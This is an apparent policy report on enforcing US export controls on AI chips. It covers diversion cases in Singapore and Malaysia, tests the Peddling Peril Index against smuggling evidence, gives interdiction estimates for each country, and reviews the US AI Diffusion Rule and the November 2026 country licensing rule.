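The penalty for blocked checks falls on companies, which gives them a reason to press their government to cooperate. There is some evidence that this pressure works. In December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after Chinese officials allowed the checks.

However, 60 days can be long enough to move chips elsewhere. In the Malaysian scheme that The Information investigated, the chips stayed in a rented data centre for only weeks before they went to China. A government could comply with the policy by allowing every check on the 59th day, which would give diverters time to remove the chips. An assessor should therefore ask how many checks the government refused, how many days passed between each request and visit, and whether the company had notice.

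Even prompt checks that find nothing are limited evidence. Suppose that ten of Malaysia's 117 data centres had moved servers out illegally, and officials visited ten of the 117 at random. They would have a 61 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten offending sites. If replicas or false papers fooled officials at half of those sites, the chance of finding anything would fall to 36 per cent.

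### Megaspeed and what investigators told each other

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with 50,000 unexplained chips, shows how much a country's enforcement can depend on information held abroad. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice. Singapore's police and customs opened theirs in February 2025. Singapore first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out an end-use check at the company, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). By then, the two investigations had overlapped for about four months.

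Tham reports that the check covered goods, documents and compliance with end-use rules. But the servers under investigation had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, so a visit to the company in Singapore could not establish where they were. To find out whether someone had sent them on from Malaysia, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore, the police needed records from where the servers originated and where they ended up.

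Supermicro, one of the suppliers, "provided limited cooperation", according to the ministry. Singaporean officials raised this with the American authorities on 7 July 2025, and from September the police repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. By November 2026 they had received "limited information or assistance" about the company. Earlier, in February 2026, the police concluded that there was not enough evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations. They issued the former executive a warning for giving them inaccurate information and barred the executive from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people is still open. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

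This is Singapore's account, and the US government has not answered it in detail. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the $2.5 billion case. American prosecutors may have had good reasons to hold back. For part of this period they were building a criminal case against a Supermicro co-founder, and sharing evidence could have alerted suspects. Better records also might not have changed the outcome for the former chief executive. Still, Supermicro was helping Taiwanese prosecutors, so an assessor who compared the speed of the two investigations would partly be measuring how much Supermicro told each government.

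Malaysia also appears to have lacked information or waited for it. Teoh reports that on 10 November 2026 the trade minister said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and had not cleared the company. It was also checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. The prime minister said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request.

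Singapore says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", which it did not name. The two countries' statements are consistent if the police inquired informally or never asked Malaysia. Either way, Malaysia had reason to look into the company before November, because newspapers had reported on the American investigation in October 2025. Malaysian customs officers have seized servers at the airport, but waiting for a formal request before investigating a company gives a diverter more time. The Malaysian government's change of tone on 13 November suggests that it is sensitive to outside pressure. That is useful evidence, but weaker than an investigation it starts itself.

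Delay matters most when smugglers use the same method repeatedly. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), the 41 alleged transactions in Singapore took place between May 2024 and February 2025, or about four a month. If they were evenly spaced, a warning two months after the first would have been too late to stop the earliest transactions but could still have helped prevent about 33 of the 41.

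Shared information can also raise a country's interdiction probability without any change in its law or staff. In the earlier worked example, if American sales records let officials see 60 per cent of attempts instead of 30, they would stop 3,840 chips instead of 1,920. The gain would disappear if the United States stopped sharing. An American assessor should therefore check how quickly American agencies answered a country's questions before marking it down for slow investigations.

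Singapore and the United States both now say they want closer cooperation. They agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, Singapore's prime minister said the two countries were working on a mechanism to share information and let the United States "do its own enforcement" (Wong, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). He said Singapore did not have full information on where the chips end up, and that when it asked the United States for information, "not all of it was forthcoming."

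The mechanism would make Singapore more useful to American investigators without changing Singaporean law. Neither government has announced the details that will determine its value. The most useful provisions would be lists of serial numbers that inspectors could check against the hardware in racks, a deadline for replies, and permission to use shared records as evidence in court. An assessor could test the mechanism within a year by asking how many requests each side made and what the median response time was.

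### What a record of dual-use cases predicts

Chip cases are recent and few, so an assessor may also look at how a country has handled cases involving other goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools or missile components. These cases require many of the same skills. Officers have to recognise unfamiliar equipment, investigators have to trace payments through shell companies, and prosecutors have to explain technical specifications to a judge. A country that has won convictions in several such cases probably has a better chance of acting on chip smuggling than one that has never finished a case.

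How much an assessor can learn from past cases depends on how much relevant trade the country handles. Suppose the assessor thinks a state's enforcement is equally likely to be strong or weak. To use illustrative figures, a strong state that is a busy hub might have a 70 per cent chance of completing at least one dual-use case in five years, and a weak one a 20 per cent chance. A completed case would then raise the probability that enforcement is strong from 50 to 78 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it to 27 per cent. In a country with little relevant trade, the chances might be 10 and 3 per cent. A completed case would then raise the probability to 77 per cent, but the absence of one would lower it only to 48 per cent. An empty record is therefore a warning sign in a country like Malaysia or Thailand, but almost no evidence of weak enforcement in one like Laos.

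Past enforcement cases predict a country's ability to punish smugglers better than its ability to intercept shipments. Singapore's charges and the American indictment both came after the servers had left. Seizures and random inspections are better evidence of whether officers will find the next shipment. Prosecutions affect that shipment mainly through deterrence. The six people Singapore is still investigating are all abroad, so charging them might have little effect unless another country arrests them.

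Old cases, such as the Khan network's use of a Malaysian factory, deserve less weight because laws and staff change. Cases from the past three or four years are more relevant but the least likely to have reached a verdict. For chips, an assessor has to rely mostly on unfinished cases and should revise the assessment as courts decide them. An acquittal or a collapsed trial in Singapore or Taiwan would be a reason to doubt that general offences such as fraud can substitute for a law that controls the chips directly.

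## Combining the indicators and testing whether they predict diversion

Laws, customs figures, past routes, corruption scores and court cases each describe part of a country's enforcement, so an assessor needs a way to combine them. The best-known public attempt is the Peddling Peril Index (PPI), a worldwide ranking of strategic trade controls by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-profit that works mainly on nuclear proliferation. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method and scores, using information from 2022 and 2023. It follows editions from 2017, 2019 and 2021. A new edition is meant to appear every two years, but no later one seems to have come out.

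### How the index works

The index has 104 indicators in five groups. Each indicator has a low, medium or high impact, worth 5, 10 or 15 raw points. The institute converts each group's raw total to a score with a fixed maximum, and the five maximums add up to 1,300.

| Group | Indicators | Maximum points | World average | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment (treaties and memberships) | 21 | 100 | 58% | 43 | 70 |
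| Legislation | 14 | 200 | 63% | 198 | 192 |
| Ability to monitor and detect strategic trade | 19 | 200 | 54% | 145 | 166 |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 22 | 400 | 30% | 190 | 265 |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 28 | 400 | 42% | 305 | 348 |
| Total | 104 | 1,300 | 579 points | 881 | 1,041 |

Because the groups have different raw totals, the value of an indicator depends on its group:

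value in the final score = raw points × group maximum ÷ group's raw total

The PPI already includes customs and corruption scores, so an assessor who adds them to it counts both twice. The World Bank's customs score carries 10 of the 185 raw points in its group, which is scaled to 200, so it is worth at most 10 × 200 ÷ 185, or about 11 points. A country's rank on the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) is worth up to 19 points. A public register of who owns companies is worth 30, nearly three times the customs score.

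Nine indicators subtract points for actions such as violating UN sanctions on North Korea. Scores run from −188 for North Korea to 1,083 for France. Countries score much higher on having laws than on enforcing them, which supports treating the two separately.

The index also sorts countries into three tiers. Tier One has 56 countries that can supply goods for weapons of mass destruction, Tier Two has 58 that smugglers might use for transshipment, and Tier Three has the other 86. Singapore ranks first in Tier Two and Malaysia fifth.

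The institute designed the index to find weak points in controls on nuclear and other weapons goods. Some indicators have little to do with chips, such as whether a country has a nuclear industry association that works against proliferation. Others are relevant, including whether a country enforces its transit rules, how well it investigates crime and whether it explains the rules to exporters.

The index does not measure whether a country's control list covers AI chips, how many chips arrive, whether data centres must report them, or who rents them. Malaysia scored 198 of 200 points for legislation, based on data collected about two years before it required permits for AI chips. Singapore scored 192 and still has no permit requirement specific to AI chips.

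The institute started with about 150 possible indicators and dropped many for lack of data. For example, it could not measure officials' access to technical experts who can identify goods, or how well domestic intelligence agencies can detect smuggling networks. These indicators would have helped to estimate how often officials see a diverted server and recognise it.

### A test across eight hubs

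If the index predicts chip diversion, countries with higher scores should have had less of it in 2024 and 2025. The table lists eight places on known chip routes, with their scores on the PPI, on monitoring and detection, and on the 2025 CPI. The monitoring score stands in for customs quality because it includes the World Bank's 2023 customs score. The last column ranks the places by the amount of diversion alleged or recorded, from 1 (least) to 8 (most).

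| Place | PPI | Monitoring (of 200) | CPI 2025 | Evidence of chip diversion | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,041 | 166 | 84 | 917 servers in the Aperia fraud case; unexplained chips at Megaspeed | 6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 898 | 166 | 69 | No prominent public case | 1 |
| Malaysia | 881 | 145 | 52 | $3.2 billion gap in server trade with China | 8 |
| India | 780 | 159 | 39 | A drug company's alleged shipments to Russia | 5 |
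| Thailand | 776 | 153 | 33 | A company that allegedly helped to divert billions of dollars of servers | 7 |
| Taiwan | 734 | 104 | 68 | 74 servers allegedly sent to China | 4 |
| Indonesia | 600 | 135 | 34 | 50 of those 74 servers | 3 |
| Vietnam | 394 | 110 | 41 | Six shipments worth $642,060 | 2 |

The order of the countries is a judgement, because the evidence mixes trade gaps, indictments and press reports. India's place is especially uncertain, and some of the Taiwanese shipments may date from 2026. The test should ideally use older CPI scores, although the scores change slowly.

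Hong Kong is not in the table because US rules treat it as a destination much like mainland China, and because Albright and colleagues give it the same scores as the mainland in all five groups. Its PPI score therefore doesn't separately assess Hong Kong's officials.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 if the country with the best score has the least diversion, the second best has the second least, and so on. It is −1 if the order is exactly reversed. For each country, subtract the diversion rank from the PPI rank and square the difference:

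| Place | PPI rank (1 = best) | Diversion rank (1 = least) | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 3 | 8 | −5 | 25 |
| India | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Thailand | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Vietnam | 8 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| Sum | | | | 112 |

correlation = 1 − (6 × 112) ÷ (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − 672 ÷ 504 ≈ −0.33

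Countries with better PPI scores had somewhat more diversion. The same calculation gives −0.02 for the legislation score alone, −0.10 for monitoring, −0.38 for financing, −0.33 for enforcement and +0.17 for the CPI.

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. With only eight countries, two unrelated rankings often have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction, and a value would have to be beyond about ±0.74 to be surprising. The data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to +0.5. If the true correlation were +0.5, which would make the index quite useful, a test on eight countries would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 30 countries.

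A single case can also change the result. Adding Hong Kong, which has the most diversion, shifts the PPI correlation from −0.33 to −0.05. If investigators found that the United Arab Emirates had more diversion than the other seven, the correlation would become −0.81, which would look like strong evidence that countries with better controls have more smuggling.

The test also compares total amounts of diversion, which depend on how many chips a country imports, and adding more countries would not solve this problem. Vietnam could lose a much larger share of its chips to diversion than Malaysia and still rank near the bottom because it imports far fewer. Dividing diversion by imports would be fairer, but it requires import figures collected the same way for every country. Epoch AI's estimates of chip imports, based on customs records, could supply some of them.

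### The index and trade with Russia

Albright and colleagues made their own comparison with the flow of restricted goods to Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They examined 32 countries that had played some part in supplying Russia, including 18 that BIS had named as common transshipment points. The 18 include Singapore, Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

As a group, the 18 countries score above the world average in all five parts of the index. Their average total is 776 points, compared with 579 for the world, and only China and Nicaragua fall below the world average. Kazakhstan, which belongs to a customs union with Russia, ranks 43rd of 200.

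The institute concluded that even countries with strong controls are vulnerable when a new threat arises. It also noted that reforms should be easier in countries that already have good systems. Both points are plausible, but exposure probably explains much of the pattern, as it does for hubs that adopted export control laws early. The institute collected its data while the diversion was happening, so the comparison isn't a forecast.

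Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the four countries that sent Russia weapons or military equipment, averaged −85 out of 400 for enforcement. This is weak support for the index because their low scores partly reflect the conduct they appear to predict: the index deducts points from governments that violate controls themselves.

Willingness distinguished the countries on the BIS list from others much better than the scores did. The 41 highest-scoring countries are the United States, 34 that had committed to export controls on Russia similar to the American ones, and six that had not: Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico, Israel, Malaysia and South Africa. BIS listed none of the 34 and all of the six except Malaysia.

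BIS may have avoided naming allies, so the real difference could be smaller. Albright and colleagues identified Estonia, Finland and Latvia, all among the 34, as further routes to Russia. Still, the pattern suggests that an assessor should check whether a government has adopted the chip rule itself before judging how good its general controls are.

A better test of the index would compare scores from the 2021 edition, which came out before the invasion, with the share of sanctioned goods that went missing on the way to each country. Trade records would provide that share for far more than eight countries, and because the sanctions were sudden, countries' scores had little time to change in response. Even if the scores predicted those losses, the result would concern goods that travel to Russia by road and rail, and might not apply to servers that leave Kuala Lumpur by air.

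### Choosing a formula

The choice of weights does not change the ranking of these eight places. The PPI gives financing and enforcement four times the weight of international commitment, because the institute wanted to measure practice more than promises. The order would be the same if all five groups counted equally. It would also be the same if an assessor used only legislation, monitoring and enforcement, and either multiplied the three scores or took the lowest. All four methods therefore give a correlation of −0.33, and better measurements would help more than a better formula.

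The method of combining scores matters more when a country's scores are uneven. Mainland China has 98.5 per cent of the points for legislation, 81 per cent for monitoring and 14.5 per cent for enforcement. The plain average is 65 per cent, which looks respectable, but the product is 12 per cent and the lowest score is 14.5 per cent.

Interdiction probability is the product of four probabilities, so multiplying the scores reflects how shipments get through better than averaging them does. An average lets an excellent law make up for a lack of inspections. The lowest score is a quick way to find what to fix, but it ignores the combined effect of moderate weaknesses. The 12 per cent figure is useful only for comparing countries, because PPI percentages are not probabilities. It does not mean that China stops 12 per cent of diverted shipments.

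Trying many formulas on the same eight countries would eventually produce one that fits by luck. An assessor should therefore choose the formula and write down the predictions before looking at the diversion figures.

The PPI handles missing data in different ways. A country that the CPI does not cover gets no points for low corruption, as if it were the most corrupt in the world. The PPI also deducts points based on a second corruption index, and a country missing from that index loses none, as if it were the least corrupt. Andorra and Monaco are missing from both indexes. The institute used inspection data from 2018 and earlier where newer figures did not exist.

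When data for an indicator is missing, an assessor can calculate the score twice, once with the worst plausible value and once with the best. If the country's position changes between the two, it is best recorded as "unknown". Filling gaps with a regional average hides this uncertainty and is particularly misleading for a hub such as Singapore, which is unlike its neighbours.

Governments can raise their PPI scores without stopping more illegal shipments. Putting the list of controlled goods where a researcher can find it in about ten minutes earns up to 19 points, and sending the UN five reports on North Korean sanctions earns about 9. Both steps are worthwhile, but neither makes officers more likely to inspect the right shipments.

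The institute encourages governments to improve their scores and shares detailed results with those that ask, so that they can find what it calls "low-hanging fruits". This suits an index meant to promote reform, but it is less suitable for licensing, because a country's access to chips could then depend on paperwork. Indicators that are hard to fake are safer, such as the results of random inspections or of unannounced test shipments that officials from another agency send through the airport.

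### Asking experts

Some factors have no public data, so someone has to make a judgement. The PPI allows for this, but loosely. After discussion among experts, the institute adjusted the financing scores of 13 countries. It also left its 2019 deductions for about two dozen sanctioned countries unchanged.

In a more careful procedure, an organiser asks several experts separately for numerical answers to the same precise question, such as "Of 100 AI servers that leave Kuala Lumpur airport with a false description, how many would officers open?" Each expert gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, with reasons. The organiser shares the estimates without names, the experts discuss them, and each then revises privately. The organiser should also ask some questions with known answers, such as how many consignments an airport handled last year, and give less weight to experts whose ranges often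 miss the true answer.

The organiser should also multiply each expert's own factors before combining the experts' answers. Suppose one expert thinks that officers see 10 per cent of diverted servers and recognise 80 per cent of those, while another thinks they see 50 per cent and recognise 20 per cent. Their products are 8 and 10 per cent, which average 9 per cent. Averaging the factors first gives 30 per cent times 50 per cent, or 15 per cent, which is higher than either expert's estimate.

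Experts can also make the same mistake. A panel of American officials, for example, might share a mistaken impression of Malaysia that a freight forwarder in Penang would correct. The panel should therefore include people from logistics, customs and the country being assessed.

### Malaysia

The two assessments below cover physical diversion in early December 2026. The percentages are judgements. "Medium" confidence means that a legal text or several actual cases support the range, and "low" means that the range rests mostly on inference.

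| Factor | Estimate | Confidence | Main evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May lawfully stop the shipment | 70–95% | Medium | Permits for US-origin AI chips since July 2025 | An order whose wording leaves out servers built in Taiwan |
| Sees it | 5–30% | Low | Two airport seizures, small beside the earlier trade gap; poor records of chip buyers | Results of random inspections of outbound cargo |
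| Recognises the chips | 40–80% | Low | Officers identified servers described as components | A test in which officers sort controlled from uncontrolled servers |
| Acts | 60–90% | Medium | Officers seized both shipments, but the trade ministry did not investigate Speedmatrix (Megaspeed's Malaysian arm) without evidence or a foreign request | Charges, or a suspicious shipment that officials release |

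Multiplying the midpoints of the four factors gives an interdiction probability of about 6 per cent. The lowest values give 1 per cent and the highest 21 per cent, although the four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The rough comparison of airport seizures with the trade gap gave 1.5 to 4 per cent, which falls in the lower part of this range.

Seeing is the weakest factor. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 1 December 2026 that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. If a customer register and better targeting raised the midpoint for seeing from 17.5 to 35 per cent, the interdiction probability would rise to about 13 per cent. A list of importers supplied by the United States would help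 in the meantime, but it would miss chips that reached Malaysia through a buyer in another country.

Malaysia seems increasingly willing to enforce controls. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government will tell the developers of 117 approved data-centre projects to comply once Washington formally communicates its requirements. Customs and other enforcement agencies are helping to review past shipments, according to Alhadjri and Zain. The review is stronger evidence than the promise to notify developers, because it could lead to charges against local companies. If the review ends without published findings, confidence in the "acts" estimate should fall.

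Malaysia's exposure remains high. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, CNA reports. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled, so fewer chips may arrive in 2027. If diversion then fell, that would not show that enforcement had improved.

An assessor can be fairly confident that Malaysia has little ability to enforce limits on remote use of the chips, because data centres need not disclose their end users.

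### Singapore

| Factor | Estimate | Confidence | Main evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May lawfully stop the shipment | 30–70% | Medium | No permit written for AI chips; fraud law and the existing control list cover some shipments | AI chips added to the list, or a model-by-model check against it |
| Sees it | 5–30% | Low | Police learned of the Aperia servers from a tip, after the servers had begun to leave | Inspection rates for transit cargo; serial numbers from the United States |
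| Recognises the chips | 50–90% | Low | An established permit system for strategic goods, but little public record of AI server seizures | Seizures, or a test of officers |
| Acts | 70–95% | Medium | Charges against five people and six companies; an American end-use check at Megaspeed | Acquittals, or a refusal to let American officials visit |

Singapore's midpoints give about 5 per cent, and its extremes give 0.5 and 18 per cent. This range overlaps almost entirely with Malaysia's, so the evidence does not show which country is more likely to stop a diverted server. Singapore scores 160 points higher on the PPI, but much of that lead comes from areas such as financial supervision and treaty membership, which relate only indirectly to whether an officer detains a server.

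The two countries need different reforms. If Singapore added AI chips to its control list, raising the legal factor to 95 per cent, its interdiction probability would nearly double to about 10 per cent. The same change would do little for Malaysia, which already has a rule on them.

Singapore's government said on 16 November 2026 that it did "not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). This commits the government to protecting the country's reputation, but not to enforcing the American rule.

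The estimate for Singapore covers only goods that pass through its territory. Companies sell many chips through Singapore but ship them elsewhere, so its ports have no chance of intercepting them. Singapore can act against the people who arrange these sales, but only after investigators have found them. Its main strength is therefore punishment and the deterrence that may follow, which the four factors do not include. A conviction in the Aperia case with a long prison sentence would be the best evidence of that strength, and charges against Megaspeed would show that it extends to a large company.

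## Using country assessments to decide who may receive chips

A licensing authority has to decide whether sellers need permission to send chips to Malaysia, even if an honest estimate of the share of diverted shipments the country stops ranges from 1 to 21 per cent. Since 2007 the US government has tried four times to turn judgements about other countries' controls into export rules. Only the latest, from November 2026, has taken effect for named countries.

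### Two early lists that stayed empty

In February 2007 BIS proposed, but never adopted, a new "Country Group C: Destinations of Diversion Concern" in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Exporters would have needed licences for more of the goods they sent to countries in this group. BIS suggested choosing the countries by the volume of goods passing through them, the adequacy of their export controls, their record of failing to stop diversion, and their readiness and ability to help American officials intercept shipments. The volume of goods measures a country's exposure to diversion rather than how well it enforces controls.

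The notice named no country, but exporters widely took the United Arab Emirates to be its main target because so many goods reached Iran through Dubai. The UAE passed an import and export control law later that year but did not set up the committee that administers it until 2009, so the threat seems to have led to a statute sooner than to enforcement.

Congress returned to the idea in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which President Obama signed on 1 July 2010. The director of national intelligence had to report which governments were allowing diversion to Iran, and the president had to designate any country that allowed "substantial" diversion. A government "allowed" diversion if it knew, or had reason to know, that smugglers were using its territory. The factors for designation were close to those of 2007. Once a country was designated, exporters would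 have needed licences to send it sensitive goods, with a presumption of denial, although the president could delay this for a country that was improving its controls. No president has publicly designated a country under the act.

Malaysia's lower house passed the Strategic Trade Bill in April 2010, shortly before the country's prime minister met Obama in Washington. The Iran act was not yet law, but the Senate had passed a version in January. The threat of the act may have hurried Malaysia, though the Khan network's use of a Malaysian factory had already given the US and Malaysian governments a reason to want a law.

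In both countries, the prospect of a list probably helped produce legislation without interrupting lawful trade. But the legislation did not prevent later diversion. The UAE's imports of Western goods jumped after the 2022 sanctions on Russia, and BIS named the country as a common transshipment point.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted every country into three groups by how freely it could buy AI chips. The framework became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and commentators called the groups tiers.

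| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil | Licences, approved companies and a national cap |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

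The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100e a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. Large companies could also apply for approved status, which gave them separate allowances. An approved American or allied cloud company, for example, could put up to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle-tier country.

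BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have taken measures to prevent diversion, and the country's companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The second criterion concerns alliances rather than customs enforcement, and BIS published no scores for either. Taiwan, in the top tier, has 734 points on the Peddling Peril Index, fewer than Singapore (1,041) and Malaysia (881), which are both in the middle tier. Taiwan's position in the chip supply chain probably mattered more than the quality of its controls, since most of the chips are made there and a cap would have made little sense.

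A cap limits how many chips enter a country, so a government that knows little about foreign customs services can use one without an accurate estimate of the interdiction probability. If a country imports 50,000 chips and people try to divert a tenth of them, at most 5,000 can leak, even if officials stop none. If the country imported 500,000 chips and people tried to divert the same share, officials would have to stop 90 per cent of attempts to keep the leak at 5,000.

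The same arithmetic shows how much a government would have had to improve enforcement to offset a doubled cap. Suppose it stopped 6 per cent of attempts, the figure given by the midpoints of Malaysia's four factors. With 50,000 chips and a tenth of them at risk, about 4,700 would get out. With 100,000 chips and the same share at risk, it would have to stop 53 per cent of attempts to keep the leak at that level. An agreement that produced a new permit and some training would be unlikely to achieve this.

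The caps were also very crude. India and Iceland would have had the same allowance. The DayOne campus in Johor alone has an estimated 584,000 H100e, nearly twelve times Malaysia's cap, so the country's recent growth would have depended almost entirely on approved companies. The exemption for small orders would also have let ten front companies with hidden common owners together buy 17,000 H100e a year without any of it counting toward the cap.

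Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS objected that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster mentions protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that BIS had still not formally rescinded it, and BIS did so only in November 2026. Because the caps never applied, there is no record of whether they would have reduced diversion.

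### The November 2026 rule

The new rule replaced a worldwide ranking with a short list. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfer them within those countries. BIS attributes the choice to "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the rule's summary, but refers to an "unacceptable" risk in the background section. These are different standards, because roughly half the world's countries could have a higher risk than normal, and a government might accept some of those risks.

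BIS does not explain how the five countries met either standard. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a small commentary site, notes that the rule does not set out the evidence for each country. It also raises the question of how much of the problem new licences can solve compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The government may have classified evidence that it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check the finding, and the listed countries have no specific claims to answer.

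The way the government made the rule adds to the difficulty. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside BIS. BIS has the licence applications, end-use checks and investigators' files that would support a judgement about a country, and it is unclear how much the rule's drafters relied on them. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the government also issued the rule without first asking for public comment. It had a reason to move quickly, since Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2023 while Japan and the Netherlands prepared their controls. The public can comment until 19 January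 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

Trade records or official allegations provide public evidence of diversion for the four Southeast Asian countries. This evidence supports a finding that the countries are exposed to diversion, but it is much weaker evidence of whether their customs officers are worse than those elsewhere.

Brazil has no comparable public case. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains why Brazil is listed, and suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre under construction in the port of Pecém for TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. If so, the worry is who will use the chips rather than whether they will leave Brazil. The rule's separate control on remote access exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos to show.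 If Brazil had not been listed, a Brazilian company might therefore have needed no licence to buy chips and rent them to TikTok for that purpose.

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do monthly. The exemption spares the large American cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and can easily be taken to court in the United States. But an American address is weak evidence that a buyer is honest. Prosecutors allege that diverters used Janford Realtor in Florida and ALX Solutions in California. A smuggler could set up a similar parent company with a subsidiary in Malaysia, though the monthly reports would at least give BIS the buyer's name.

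Those reports could also help the listed countries. If BIS shared them, Malaysian inspectors would have part of the customer register they lack, but the reports would not cover buyers who hold licences or who obtained chips before the rule.

The commerce secretary may add a country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Commerce will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. BIS's summary does not mention a test for removing a country from the list. The 2010 Iran act at least let the president delay the penalty for a government that was improving its controls.

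### Which routes the list reaches

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS created these groups for other purposes. D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 missile technology and D:5 arms embargoes. Together with the new list, these groups give this coverage for the places that appear in the evidence on chip diversion.

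| Place | Does a sale to an ordinary local buyer need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Hong Kong | Yes, as part of China |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, through D:4 |
| Vietnam | Yes, through D:1, if it is still a member |
| India | Apparently not |
| Taiwan, Japan | No |
| Britain, France, Germany, Denmark | No |

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that a sale anywhere in the world still needs a licence if the buyer is headquartered in China or the seller knows the chips will go on to China. The country list matters for buyers who appear local but hide the chips' real destination.

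India appears to be outside the country requirement because BIS removed it from several D groups in 2011 and placed it among close partners in 2018. C4ADS found that restricted chips had been shipped through India, but prosecutors or journalists have named far fewer consignments there than in Malaysia, so leaving India out may be reasonable on grounds of volume. Shreya Life Sciences, the Mumbai company that allegedly sent chips to Russia, obtained them mainly from Malaysia, and Malaysia's listing might now cover the first leg of that route.

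Taiwan's prosecution gives a rough test of the list's coverage. Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, where a sale to an ordinary buyer would now need a licence. Sixteen went straight from Taiwan to China, which already required a licence. The other eight went through a company in Japan and would still face no country-based review. The list would have added a check for about two-thirds of the servers, unless the smugglers had sent more of them through Japan.

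Smugglers would probably change routes. Sellers had begun buying chips in Europe by late 2025 as Washington tightened controls on Southeast Asia, and none of the four European countries they used is on the list. The power to add countries helps only if the government notices a new route soon after it opens. New routes for sanctioned goods into Russia took two to four months to emerge.

Vietnam's status shows that a country's place in these groups can depend on matters unrelated to its customs service. In February 2026 Hanoi announced that President Trump had promised to "instruct the relevant agencies" to take Vietnam off the restricted list, according to The Star's *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi* (2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) reports the promise along with $37.2 billion of memorandums signed on the same visit.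 Vietnam was still asking for removal in June, according to *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026) from Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet.

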